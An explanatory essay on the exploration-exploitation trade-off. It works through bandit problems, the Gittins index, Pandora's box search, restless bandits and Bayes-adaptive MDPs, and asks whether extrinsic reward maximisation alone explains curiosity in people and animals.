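# Exploration as reward maximisation under uncertainty, and whether it explains curiosity

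## Choices that both pay and teach

In the study of decision making, exploration means choosing an action that is not the best by current estimates, or choosing one partly to learn from it. Exploitation means choosing the action with the highest expected immediate reward given current beliefs. A diner who goes back to a restaurant she likes is exploiting what she knows. She is exploring if she tries the new place across the road to find out what it is like, even though she expects a slightly worse meal.

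There are two broad explanations of why anyone would make that sacrifice. One appeals only to extrinsic reward, the payoff that the environment delivers, such as money, food or points in a game. The diner has many dinners ahead of her, and a good discovery tonight improves the rest of them. The other appeals to intrinsic reward, a value that the agent itself assigns to novelty, surprise or learning, regardless of what the environment delivers. A diner motivated by intrinsic reward might try the new place even on her last night in town. Both kinds of reward can lead to the same action, so seeing an agent explore does not settle which explanation is right. To tell them apart, it helps to work out how much exploration extrinsic reward alone would justify, and when, and then look for behaviour that departs from this.

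### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for that calculation is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoff distributions it does not know and can learn only by choosing them. The options are called "arms", after the lever on a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the first statement of the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale. Thompson was thinking of treatments, and of cases where data come in slowly or the individuals treated are valuable. He saw no objection to using even scant data to guide the next choice while more accumulated. The problem soon became known for its difficulty, and Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping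 it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, framed the problem as a wager. A player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, and receives a dollar for every head. Only her total winnings count, and she never has to say which coin is better. Each toss she uses to learn about a coin therefore also wins her a dollar or nothing.

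Robbins compared a few rules by what was later called regret, the reward lost compared with always tossing the better coin. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss on average. If she keeps a coin after a head and switches after a tail, her long-run loss is never more than 17.2 cents a toss. Robbins also described a rule whose average loss approaches zero as the tosses continue. The player tosses whichever coin has the better record so far, except on certain tosses, set in advance and increasingly rare, when she must toss a particular coin regardless of its record. These forced tosses are exploration. Without them, a few early tails on the better coin could leave her tossing the worse one for good.

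That result concerns the very long run, so a player with only ten tosses can't use it to decide how many to make with the coin that looks worse. To decide, she needs to specify how much future rewards matter and what she believes about the coins.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual ways of valuing future rewards. With a finite horizon, the agent maximises expected reward over a fixed number of remaining choices. With discounting, the agent multiplies a reward's value by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a dollar two steps away is worth 81 cents now. The discount factor can be read as an interest rate or as the probability of surviving to the next step. The horizon or discount factor determines how much immediate reward the agent should give up for information, since information has value only through the choices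 still to come.

### Beliefs about a success rate

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and its success rate is unknown. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it to a posterior as results arrive. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so the average rate is 1/2.

After one success, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each rate by that rate, because an arm that pays 80% of the time was four times as likely to produce the success as an arm that pays 20% of the time. The flat distribution becomes a sloping one, and its average rises to 2/3. After one failure instead, the average falls to 1/3. Starting from the uniform prior, the posterior always belongs to a family of curves called Beta distributions, and two numbers fix which one: successes plus one, and failures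 plus one. With w successes in n pulls the agent's estimate of the chance that the next pull pays is

(w + 1) / (n + 2).

An arm with one success in two pulls and an arm with fifty in a hundred both have an estimate of 1/2, but the next result would move the first estimate more. One more success would raise the first to 3/5 and the second only to 52/103, or about 0.505.

### One, two and three pulls

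Suppose the agent now has two arms. The safe arm gives a known reward s on every pull. The agent has a uniform prior over the unknown arm's success rate. It aims to maximise its expected total reward, without discounting. Backward induction finds the best choices by solving the last one first, then using that answer to solve the one before it.

Suppose the agent has one pull left. The unknown arm pays 1/2 on average and the safe arm pays s, so the agent should try the unknown arm only if s is below 1/2. It will see the result, but it will have no further choice in which to use it.

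**Two pulls left.** Suppose the agent starts with the unknown arm. Half the time it sees a success and its estimate rises to 2/3; half the time it sees a failure and the estimate falls to 1/3. It then has one pull left and takes whichever arm looks better. If s lies between 1/3 and 2/3, that means staying after a success and going to the safe arm after a failure. The expected total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × s) = 5/6 + s/2.

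Two pulls of the safe arm give 2s. The two plans tie when 5/6 = 3s/2, or s = 5/9 (about 0.556). So if the safe arm gives 0.55, the agent should begin with the other arm, even though it expects only 0.50 from it.

The gain comes from being able to abandon the unknown arm after a bad result. The arm does not look better on average after a trial, since the average of 2/3 and 1/3 is still 1/2. With s at 0.55, the trial gives up 0.05 on the first pull. On the second pull, the agent gets 2/3 in the good case and falls back on 0.55 in the bad one, for an average of about 0.608. That is 0.058 more than it would have had without the trial, so the net gain is a little over 0.008.

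**Three pulls left.** Here the agent has to look through two rounds of learning. Take s between 0.5 and 0.7. If the first pull of the unknown arm succeeds, the estimate is 2/3 with two pulls to go. Trying the arm again yields 2/3 on that pull. With probability 2/3 it succeeds again, the estimate becomes 3/4, and the agent stays; with probability 1/3 it fails, the estimate drops back to 1/2, and the agent takes the safe arm. From this point the expected total is

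2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × s) = 7/6 + s/3,

which is better than 2s as long as s is below 0.7. If the first pull fails, the estimate is 1/3. Even a success on the next pull would only restore it to 1/2, still below s, so the agent takes the safe arm twice and collects 2s. Averaging the two branches and adding the first pull gives

1/2 + 1/2 × (7/6 + s/3) + 1/2 × 2s = 13/12 + 7s/6.

Three safe pulls give 3s. The tie is at s = 13/22, or about 0.591.

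| Pulls left | Safe payment at which the arms tie | Excess over 0.5 | Expected total at s = 0.55, unknown arm first | Expected total at s = 0.55, safe arm throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 1.108 | 1.100 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.091 | 1.725 | 1.650 |

The excess over 0.5 is an information bonus, the amount by which an option's value to the agent exceeds its expected immediate reward because of what the agent may learn from it. The calculation contains only payoffs and their probabilities, with no added term for curiosity. The bonus appears because the agent takes its later choices into account.

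The calculation compared the trial only with taking the safe arm throughout, and left out the plan of taking the safe arm now and exploring later. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, showed that this omission does not affect the result. For a broad class of discounting schemes, including a fixed number of equally weighted pulls and ordinary geometric discounting, an optimal agent that has taken the safe arm once should keep taking it. Taking the safe arm provides no new information, so delaying a worthwhile trial only leaves the agent less time to benefit from what it learns.

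The same recursion works when both arms are unknown. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a table with one entry for every record of pulls and rewards that the agent could reach, filled in from the last pull backwards. For two arms of this kind, the computation grows far more slowly with the horizon than the exponential rate they give, because four counts, the successes and failures on each arm, describe everything the agent has learned. Jacko likewise solved much larger problems than the field had commonly thought solvable.

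### The reward-only account

According to the reward-only account, maximising expected extrinsic reward under uncertainty fully explains exploration. The account contains two claims, with different kinds of evidence for each.

The first claim is that maximising reward is enough to produce exploration. An agent that doesn't value information for its own sake will still sometimes choose the arm that looks worse, if it is uncertain about the arms' rewards, has choices left, and takes those choices into account. The two-pull example proves this mathematically.

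The second claim is that people and animals explore because doing so raises their expected extrinsic reward, and to the extent that it does. No derivation can establish this, because a person might explore far more or far less than the calculated optimum, or might explore about the right amount because she enjoys new things. Robbins combined the two claims when he called the problem a simplified version of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". Mathematics can establish how an agent should learn, given its aims and its prior, but finding out how people and animals do learn requires experiments.

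The second claim can be tested only if reward means extrinsic reward. If the pleasure of finding out also counts as a reward, the account can fit any behaviour and is in effect the rival explanation. With reward restricted to extrinsic reward, the account has four testable consequences.

An agent should explore more when it has more pulls left. In the example, the tie point rises from 0.5 with one pull to 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. With enough pulls left, a trial is worthwhile against any safe payment below 1, because a trial of a given length gives up a limited amount of reward, while the benefit of finding a better arm grows with the time left to use it. An impatient agent should explore less. If it values the second of two pulls at half the first, the tie point falls from 0.556 to 0.533.

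An option should also be less worth exploring once the agent knows it well. An arm with nine successes and nine failures has an estimate of 1/2, the same as an untried arm. But with two pulls left, its tie point is 0.508, compared with 0.556 for the untried arm, because one more result would hardly change the estimate. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) proves that, for a wide family of payoff distributions, the more evidence there is behind a given estimate, the lower the safe payment needed to make the agent switch. With geometric discounting and no final pull, the tie point is the Gittins index, which extends the solution to many unknown arms.

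An agent should explore an uncertain arm only if some possible result could change a later decision. On the last pull, no later decision remains. In a two-pull game where the experimenter hides all results until the end, the agent cannot use the first result to choose the second pull, so the tie point drops back to 0.5. Exploration is also useless, though less obviously, when a safe arm yields 0.7 and two pulls are left. Even a success would raise the unknown arm's estimate only to 2/3, so the agent would choose the safe arm next either way, and trying the unknown arm would lower the expected total reward by 0.2.

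Finally, the agent should give up nothing for non-instrumental information, which is information that cannot change any later choice or payoff. The account allows a free glance at a slot machine's serial number, because a reward maximiser is indifferent to it. But an agent that gives up money, food, time or effort for the glance, while understanding that nothing depends on it, would count against the account.

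All four depend on what the agent believes. A player who suspects the game will continue after the announced last round has a reason to explore in that round, and an experimenter who does not know about the suspicion will misread the choice.

### What psychologists have meant by curiosity

Whether the reward-only account explains curiosity depends partly on the definition, and psychologists have used several. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* dates experimental work on curiosity to Berlyne in the 1950s. Berlyne treated curiosity as the motivation behind exploratory behaviour, aroused by novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict. He separated perceptual curiosity, which stimulation triggers in both people and animals, from epistemic curiosity, a drive to know that involves thought and ideas. He also distinguished specific exploration, which aims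 to resolve a particular uncertainty, from diversive exploration, which comes from boredom and looks for anything new. He tied curiosity to specific exploration and called curiosity a "condition of discomfort, due to inadequacy of information" (quoted in *Piquing Curiosity*). The later information-gap theory kept this idea of discomfort and attributed it to the gap between what a person knows and what she wants to know.

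More recent definitions of curiosity differ mainly over whether the information sought may be useful. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* defines curiosity broadly as the pursuit of information and reserves "epistemic curiosity" for pursuing it for its own sake. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) call exploration curiosity-driven when it comes from an intrinsic motivation to know and not from extrinsic rewards. *Metacognition of curiosity* goes further and defines curiosity as a desire for non-instrumental information.

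Whether the reward-only account explains curiosity depends on the definition. In the broad sense, the agent that tries the unknown arm with two pulls left is curious, and the account explains its curiosity completely. In the narrow sense, curiosity is only the information-seeking that remains once the useful part is excluded, so the account cannot explain it at all. Both conclusions follow from the definitions rather than from evidence about minds. The empirical question is how much of the exploration that people and animals do is useful for gaining reward.

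Some of it looks very much like the narrow kind. In work Butler and Harlow published in 1954, monkeys lived in dimly lit quarters with a door that looked out on the next room. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, they quickly learned to solve puzzles to open the door, and a view of a toy train was a stronger incentive than a view of a bowl of fruit. The monkeys worked to see a toy that they could neither eat nor exchange for food, although the comparison was between two sights and so does not show that monkeys prefer looking to eating.

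A defender of the reward-only account can reply that looking around has usually brought monkeys rewards, even if it didn't for these ones. *Metacognition of curiosity* similarly suggests that evolution or individual development may have produced the desire for useless information because information is generally useful. That may well be right, but it differs from the reward-only account because it explains how a monkey would come to value the view for its own sake, which makes the view an intrinsic reward.

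## The Gittins index: an exact solution for independent options

Backward induction works well for one unknown arm and a few pulls, but each additional arm multiplies the number of cases. If each pull either succeeds or fails, an arm can have any of 36 records of successes and failures after at most seven pulls. Ten such arms can have about 3.7 quadrillion joint records, and a complete plan needs a choice for each one.

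Gittins and Jones found a way round this in work they presented in 1972 and published in 1974. They assumed an endless run of pulls and an agent that discounts later rewards by a constant factor. Such an agent can give each arm a score, the Gittins index, based only on that arm's own record, and always pull the arm with the highest score. If the ten arms have the same prior, one list of 36 scores covers all of those joint records. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, repeats Whittle's story of how surprising this was. A well-known colleague said the multi-armed bandit problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved" when asked what he would say if told that it had been solved.

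### The price of an uncertain arm

The Gittins index extends the tie point in the two-pull and three-pull examples to an unlimited number of pulls. Suppose the agent can choose between an unknown arm and a safe arm that gives a reward of λ on every pull. The unknown arm's index is the value of λ at which the agent is indifferent about which arm to pull first, if it can switch from the unknown arm to the safe one at any time.

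As before, an agent that has switched to the safe arm learns nothing more and has no reason to go back, so its only decision is when to give up on the unknown arm. A plan for when to give up is called a stopping rule, and it may use only results the agent has already seen. Weber's joking example of a rule that breaks this restriction is to stop making toast seven seconds before it starts to smoke.

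Compare an agent that tries the unknown arm until some stopping rule ends the trial with one that takes the safe arm from the start. After the stop, both receive λ on every pull. Before it, the first agent collects the unknown arm's rewards in place of λ. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the expected discounted reward before the stop exceeds λ times the expected discounted number of pulls before it. Dividing one by the other gives an equivalent definition of the index:

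index = the highest value, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of pulls before stopping).

With discount factor β, reward r_t on pull t (counting from 0) and stopping time τ, this is

G = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[r_0 + βr_1 + … + β^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

For an untried arm with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9, the ratio is 0.5 if the agent stops after one pull. It is also 0.5 if the agent never stops, since the expected discounted reward is 5 over 10 discounted pulls. If the agent stops at the first failure, the ratio rises to 0.677. The chance that the first t pulls all succeed is 1/(t + 1), and summing over t with discounting gives an expected reward of 1.73 over 2.56 discounted pulls. The ratio is higher because the agent tends to pull the arm more times when the arm is good.

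The best rule is to stop when the arm's index first falls below its starting value. For this arm, the agent stops if either of the first two pulls fails but continues if the first failure comes after two successes. The resulting ratio is 0.7029, which is the arm's Gittins index.

The index can also be expressed as a single payment. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*, follows Whittle in offering the agent a lump sum to retire for good. The sum that makes retiring and continuing equally attractive is the index divided by (1 − β). At a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest sum the agent should accept to give up the untried arm is 7.03, although playing that arm forever, whatever the results, would be worth only 5.

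### Why the highest index is the best choice

An agent with many unknown arms should rank them by comparing each one with a hypothetical safe arm. This is not obvious, but researchers have proved it in many ways. Weber's *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992) gives a proof that needs almost no algebra.

If a gambler with a single arm must pay the house a charge for every pull and may leave whenever he likes, the fair charge is the highest at which he is still willing to pull. At that charge, his expected discounted profit is zero if he stops at the best time. This is the condition that defined the Gittins index λ, so the fair charge equals the index.

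If poor results push the arm's index below what the gambler is paying, he would leave, so the house cuts the charge to the arm's current index to keep him. If the results are good, the house leaves the charge unchanged. The charge therefore never rises and always equals the lowest index the arm has had so far. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an untried arm has an index of 0.7029. If it then gives a success, a failure, a success and a failure, its index moves to 0.8001, 0.6346, 0.7072 and 0.6010. The charge stays at 0.7029 after the first success, drops to 0.6346 after the first failure, stays there after the second success, and drops to 0.6010 after the second failure.

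Now the gambler has several arms, each with its own prevailing charge. His expected profit cannot exceed zero however he chooses among them, because a positive total would require a positive expected profit from at least one arm. Switching between arms doesn't help him. A delay shrinks all later profits from an arm by the same factor, which has the same effect on his expected profit as quitting the arm with some probability, and no rule for quitting gives him an expected profit above zero. So under any strategy, his expected discounted rewards are at most the expected discounted charges he pays.

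Each arm has its own sequence of charges that never rises and depends on that arm's results, not on when he pulls it. Discounting gives the most weight to early payments, so he pays the largest discounted total by always choosing the arm with the highest current charge. Weber gives the example of one arm with charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another with 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Taking the higher charge each time merges them into 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, and no other order has a larger discounted sum.

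This strategy also breaks even. The gambler loses money on average only if he abandons an arm while its index is above its charge, because he then gives up an expected profit. A gambler who always plays the arm with the highest charge leaves an arm only when the house has just cut its charge, and at that point the charge equals the index. For the same reason, the arm with the highest charge also has the highest index.

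Together, these steps show that the reward from any strategy is at most the charges paid under it. Those charges are at most the charges paid under the highest-index strategy, which equal that strategy's reward. The charges were introduced only for the proof, and removing them doesn't change the rewards, so pulling the arm with the highest index earns the most.

The theorem leads to two predictions about behaviour that the small examples did not. First, an optimal agent's preference between two arms never depends on which other arms are available, because each arm's index is calculated from that arm's record alone. Second, apart from ties, the agent's record of past results determines every choice, including when to explore, so random variation in its choices cannot raise its expected reward.

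### The information bonus in numbers

Weber's slides include a table of indices for a discount factor of 0.9. Each posterior below is one of the Beta distributions introduced earlier.

| Record | Posterior | Mean | Gittins index | Information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | Beta(1,1) | 0.5000 | 0.7029 | 0.2029 |
| 1 success | Beta(2,1) | 0.6667 | 0.8001 | 0.1334 |
| 1 failure | Beta(1,2) | 0.3333 | 0.5001 | 0.1668 |
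| 1 success, 1 failure | Beta(2,2) | 0.5000 | 0.6346 | 0.1346 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | Beta(2,3) | 0.4000 | 0.5163 | 0.1163 |
| 5 successes, 6 failures | Beta(6,7) | 0.4615 | 0.5156 | 0.0541 |
| 7 successes, 7 failures | Beta(8,8) | 0.5000 | 0.5454 | 0.0454 |

The last column is the index minus the mean, which Gittins and Wang (1992) call the learning component in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*. An agent should give up a sure reward of 0.70 per pull to try an arm with an expected reward of 0.50. After seven successes and seven failures, it should give up no more than about 0.545. Gittins and Wang proved, for success-or-failure arms and for arms with normally distributed rewards, that if two arms have the same expected immediate reward, the one whose reward rate is more uncertain has the larger learning component.

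The bonus can reverse the ranking of two arms. Suppose the arms are drugs, and a doctor wants the largest discounted number of successful treatments. The first drug has worked once and failed twice, and the second has worked five times and failed six. The second has the higher estimated success rate, 6/13 against 2/5. (Weber's slides print means of 3/7 for the first and 7/15 for the second, which do not match the counts in the table, but the order is the same.) Yet the first drug has the higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156, so the doctor should use it on the next patient. She would choose a treatment she believes is about six percentage points less likely to work, only because its result could help her treat later patients.

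With a margin of only 0.0007, the doctor would lose almost nothing by choosing the other drug, so that choice would be at most weak evidence against reward maximisation. Only choices between options with very different indices can provide much evidence about whether someone follows the indices.

An arm's index can exceed its immediate reward even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose an arm pays nothing on its first pull and 1 on every later pull, and the agent knows this. At a discount factor of 0.9, its index is 0.9. The excess comes from the later rewards that the first pull makes available. The Beta examples have no excess of this kind, because the arm's true success rate is fixed and the agent's estimate is, on average, the same after the next pull as before it. All of their excess therefore comes from information and the freedom to act on it.

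In the opposite case, an arm can only get worse with use, like a bush that has fewer berries after each visit. Heckman shows that the index of such an arm is its immediate reward. The agent needs to look only one step ahead, because pulling the arm now cannot lead to a higher reward from it later.

### How patience changes the bonus

Read as the chance of surviving to the next pull, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an average run of ten pulls, and a factor of 0.99 gives a hundred. Repeating the calculation for an untried arm with a uniform prior gives:

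| Discount factor | Average number of pulls | Gittins index | Information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.559 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.761 | 0.261 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.870 | 0.370 |

The arm is the same in every row. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should choose it over a safe payment of 0.86, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should take a safe payment of 0.56 instead. To judge whether a person explores too much, we must therefore know or estimate how much that person values later rewards.

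The index has a simpler form for very patient agents. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that, for arms with normally distributed rewards, the index approaches a quantile of the agent's distribution for the arm's mean reward as the discount factor approaches 1. The quantile's level is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent thinks there is about a 1% chance that the arm's true mean exceeds the index.

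If a very patient gambler finds that an arm pays more than the charge, he can collect the difference for a very long time, which far outweighs the cost of a few trial pulls. The charge is therefore fair only if it is so high that the arm will rarely turn out to pay more. A patient agent thus ranks arms mainly by how good they might plausibly be, and much less by how good they are on average.

### Settling on the wrong arm for good

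An agent that explores optimally often fails to find the best arm, even with unlimited time. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a shop that chooses among a few prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each one. He showed that even if the shop follows the best possible policy, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on the wrong price.

Weber's table shows how this happens. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.6 and the agent has a discount factor of 0.9. The untried arm has an index of 0.7029, so the agent tries it. If the first pull fails, the index drops to 0.5001 and the agent switches to the safe arm. If the first pull succeeds and the second fails, the index is 0.6346 and the agent keeps pulling, but another failure lowers the index to 0.5163 and the agent switches.

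Suppose the arm's true success rate is 0.8, a third higher than the safe payment. The agent abandons the arm if the first pull fails, which has probability 0.2, or if a success is followed by two failures, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Longer unlucky sequences raise the total probability of abandoning it from 0.232 to about 0.28. The agent never returns, because its estimate of the arm doesn't change without further pulls.

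After one failure, the agent still assigns a 16% probability to the arm's success rate being above 0.6. But it expects a reward of only 1/3 from the next pull, and the possible gain from discovering a high success rate, discounted and multiplied by the small chance of finding one, doesn't make up for the lower immediate reward. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would pull the arm again after the first failure.

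With two unknown arms, the agent can return to one it has dropped, but only if the other arm's index falls below the dropped arm's. Suppose it drops an arm whose index is 0.5001, and the second arm's true success rate is 0.6. The second arm's index tends towards 0.6 as results accumulate. Unless an unlucky run takes that index below 0.5001, the agent never pulls the first arm again.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's result to a general class of bandits in which following the Gittins index is optimal, and attributed incomplete learning to the discounting of future rewards. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a class of decisions broader than bandits in which an agent can give up reward for information. Under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge,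 but not necessarily to the truth. Learning the whole truth is optimal in only some cases.

A player who keeps making Robbins's forced tosses will almost surely identify the better coin, because she tests both coins infinitely often. The discounting agent would refuse most of those tosses, since a late discovery is worth little to it today. Robbins's player instead cares about her average winnings over an endless run, which no finite amount of exploring can lower.

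A person who gives up on a good restaurant after one bad meal may be doing what reward maximisation requires, given her prior and her patience, even if she looks incurious or perhaps irrational. Evidence that people stop exploring while still uncertain therefore cannot refute the reward-only account unless researchers also measure their priors and patience.

### Paying a stated price for information

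In a bandit problem, the agent pays no explicit fee for information but gives up reward to get it. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman studied a problem in which the fee is explicit. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value. For each box, she knows the distribution of the prize's possible values and the fee for opening the box. She may open boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

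Scully and Terenin (2025) work through a small case in *The Gittins Index*. Pandora already has a prize of 10 from an open box. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening either box costs 1.

Opening either box is better than taking the 10 and stopping, because she keeps the 10 if the box turns out to be empty. Without the 10, Box 1 would be worth 6 after the cost of opening it, and Box 2 only 2.6. With it, she can expect (1/2 × 14) + (1/2 × 10) − 1 = 11 if she opens Box 1 and then stops, and 10.6 if she does the same with Box 2. If she could open only one box, it should be Box 1.

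But she can open both boxes, and that changes which one she should open first. Starting with Box 1, and opening Box 2 only if Box 1 is empty, is worth 11.3. Starting with Box 2, and opening Box 1 only if Box 2 is empty, is worth 11.4. She should therefore open Box 2 first, even though it has the lower average prize and offers the smaller immediate improvement.

Pandora can use the Gittins index to find this order without comparing whole plans. A closed box's index is the prize she would need to have in hand to be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. If she has a prize g, opening Box 1 gains her 14 − g half of the time, so she solves 1/2 × (14 − g) = 1 and gets 12. For Box 2, solving 1/5 × (18 − g) = 1 gives 13. An open box's index is its prize. Pandora should open closed boxes from highest index to lowest and stop when the best prize she has found is higher than every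 remaining index. Here she opens Box 2 first, since 13 is above both 12 and 10.

Looking one step ahead fails because it compares each box with the 10 that Pandora has now. In this example the loss is only 0.1, but Scully and Terenin cite a proof that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases. A box with a small chance of a very large prize is worth opening early, because finding the prize ends the search and saves the cost of opening the other boxes.

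Weber shows that this is a bandit problem in which each box is an arm. The first pull of an arm costs the opening fee and reveals the prize, and every later pull pays the prize multiplied by (1 − β). The discounted payments from pulling an arm forever add up to the prize, so settling on that arm is equivalent to taking the prize from the box.

The boxes also show how much a reward maximiser would pay for information. If Pandora has a prize of 10 and only Box 1 is still closed, she should pay up to 2 to open it. With a prize of 12, she should pay at most 1. With a prize of 14 or more, she should pay nothing, because the contents of Box 1 are then non-instrumental information.

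### Where the theorem stops applying

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, state the main conditions: independent arms, and geometric discounting over an infinite horizon. The agent pulls one arm at a time, and unpulled arms do not change. *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making* explains that together these conditions let the agent work out the value of each arm separately, because its beliefs about an arm don't change unless it pulls that arm. If an arm changes between pulls, this separation fails.

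A fixed number of pulls is enough to make the index rule suboptimal. Suppose Arm A pays 5 on its first pull and nothing afterwards, while Arm B pays nothing on its first pull, 9 on its second and nothing after that. The agent knows these payoffs. With two pulls left, the best average payoff per pull is 5 from A and 4.5 from B. An agent that follows these averages starts with A and has no time left to collect the 9, so it receives 5 in total. Pulling B twice would have given it 9. The deadline makes an arm lose value while the agent pulls another one. In an endless run with a discount factor of 0.9, starting with A is correct, because the 9 is still available afterwards.

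This limitation directly affects the evidence because experiments with human subjects usually have a fixed number of rounds. Backward induction still gives the exact optimum for small problems of this kind, and approximate indices exist for larger ones, but the numbers in Weber's table do not apply.

Linked arms cause a different difficulty. Suppose the agent knows that one of two arms pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, but not which is which. A success on one arm gives it the same information as a failure on the other. Both pulls are therefore equally informative, so the agent should choose the arm that is more likely to be the good one, and adding an information bonus to either would be a mistake. *Choosing a Good Toolkit* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) gives a richer case, in which a person chooses each day which tools to carry and can learn what a tool is worth only by carrying it.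 Two toolkits that share a hammer are not independent arms, because she learns something about both when she carries either one.

If switching between arms has a cost, the value of pulling an arm depends on which arm the agent is already using. A score based only on an arm's own record leaves that out, and Banks and Sundaram showed that no such score is optimal in general. Switching costs are common outside the laboratory. For example, a worker who wants to find out whether she would like a job in another city has to move there first, and move again if she doesn't like it.

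Finally, arms may change while the agent is not using them. Fish stocks recover, skills fade, and a restaurant may hire a better cook. A diner could then have good reason to go back to a restaurant she rejected last year, although under the theorem's policy she would never return. Problems with such arms are called restless bandits, and no efficient exact method is known for the general problem. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2015) gives an exception that fits skill learning, in which the expected return on a risky arm rises while the agent chooses it and falls while the agent chooses a safe one. The best policy is still to continue until a stopping point, which is determined by an index of the same form as Gittins's.

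When its conditions don't hold, the index can still be a good rule, though it may not be the best one. Scully and Terenin recommend using it to design decision rules that compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one, and they report strong results in searches where the options' values are correlated. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) lists recent uses of related ideas, including adaptive clinical trials and data transmission by drones.

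All of these problems make the simplifying assumption that the agent faces the same set of arms on the next step, whichever arm it pulls. An animal that walks to a new feeding ground changes what it can reach next as well as what it knows, so it cannot choose where to go by scoring each action independently.

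## Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes: planning through one's own learning

The standard model for choices that also change the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action. The state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) writes an MDP as a tuple (S, A, R, T, T₀, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R gives the rewards, T gives the probabilities of moving between states, T₀ gives the probability of starting in each state, and γ is the discount factor.

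An agent that knows R and T can calculate the value of every state, which is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards if the agent always chooses well. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Such an agent has no use for exploration. It may cross empty ground to reach food, but it already knows that the food is there.

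### Making knowledge part of the state

Suppose instead that the agent has only a prior over the MDPs it might be in. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) replaces the physical state s with a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where h is the history of all states, actions and rewards so far. The new tuple is (S × H, A, R̄, T̄, T̄₀, γ), where H is the set of possible histories and the bars mark averages over the agent's beliefs. The agent uses the history only to form its posterior p(M | h) over the possible MDPs M, so pairing s with this posterior works equally well. Many authors call either pair a hyperstate.

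The expected reward is the average over the MDPs that the agent still considers possible:

R̄(⟨s, h⟩, a) = Σ p(M | h) R_M(s, a).

The agent averages the transition probabilities in the same way. If P_M(r, s′ | s, a) is the probability in M of receiving reward r and moving to s′, the agent's own probability is

P(r, s′ | s, h, a) = Σ p(M | h) P_M(r, s′ | s, a).

The history then grows by one entry, from h to h′ = (h, a, r, s′). The agent can calculate all of these quantities from its prior, so the BAMDP is a known MDP even though the agent doesn't know the MDP it lives in. It has a Bellman equation like any other:

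V(⟨s, h⟩) = max over a of [ R̄(⟨s, h⟩, a) + γ Σ P(r, s′ | s, h, a) V(⟨s′, h′⟩) ].

The value on the right is for the longer history h′, so when the agent compares two actions now, it accounts for the better choices it can make after seeing the results. Lidayan and colleagues say that an optimal agent must "plan through its own learning".

A policy for the BAMDP assigns an action to every possible history, as a learning rule does. Its value at the start is the average reward the rule would collect across MDPs drawn from the prior, which accounts for the reward it gives up while still learning. The policy with the highest value, called the Bayes-optimal policy, is therefore the best way of learning for an agent with that prior and discount factor. Its rewards come only from the environment.

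A bandit problem is the special case with a single physical state, where only the agent's knowledge changes.

### From adaptive control to Bayes-adaptive planning

The idea is older than the Gittins index. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *On Adaptive Control Processes*, aimed to formulate the control of imperfectly understood systems precisely and solve the resulting problems with high-speed computers. A companion RAND Corporation report, *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, combines a physical state with what they called an "information pattern" and gives a functional equation of the kind above.

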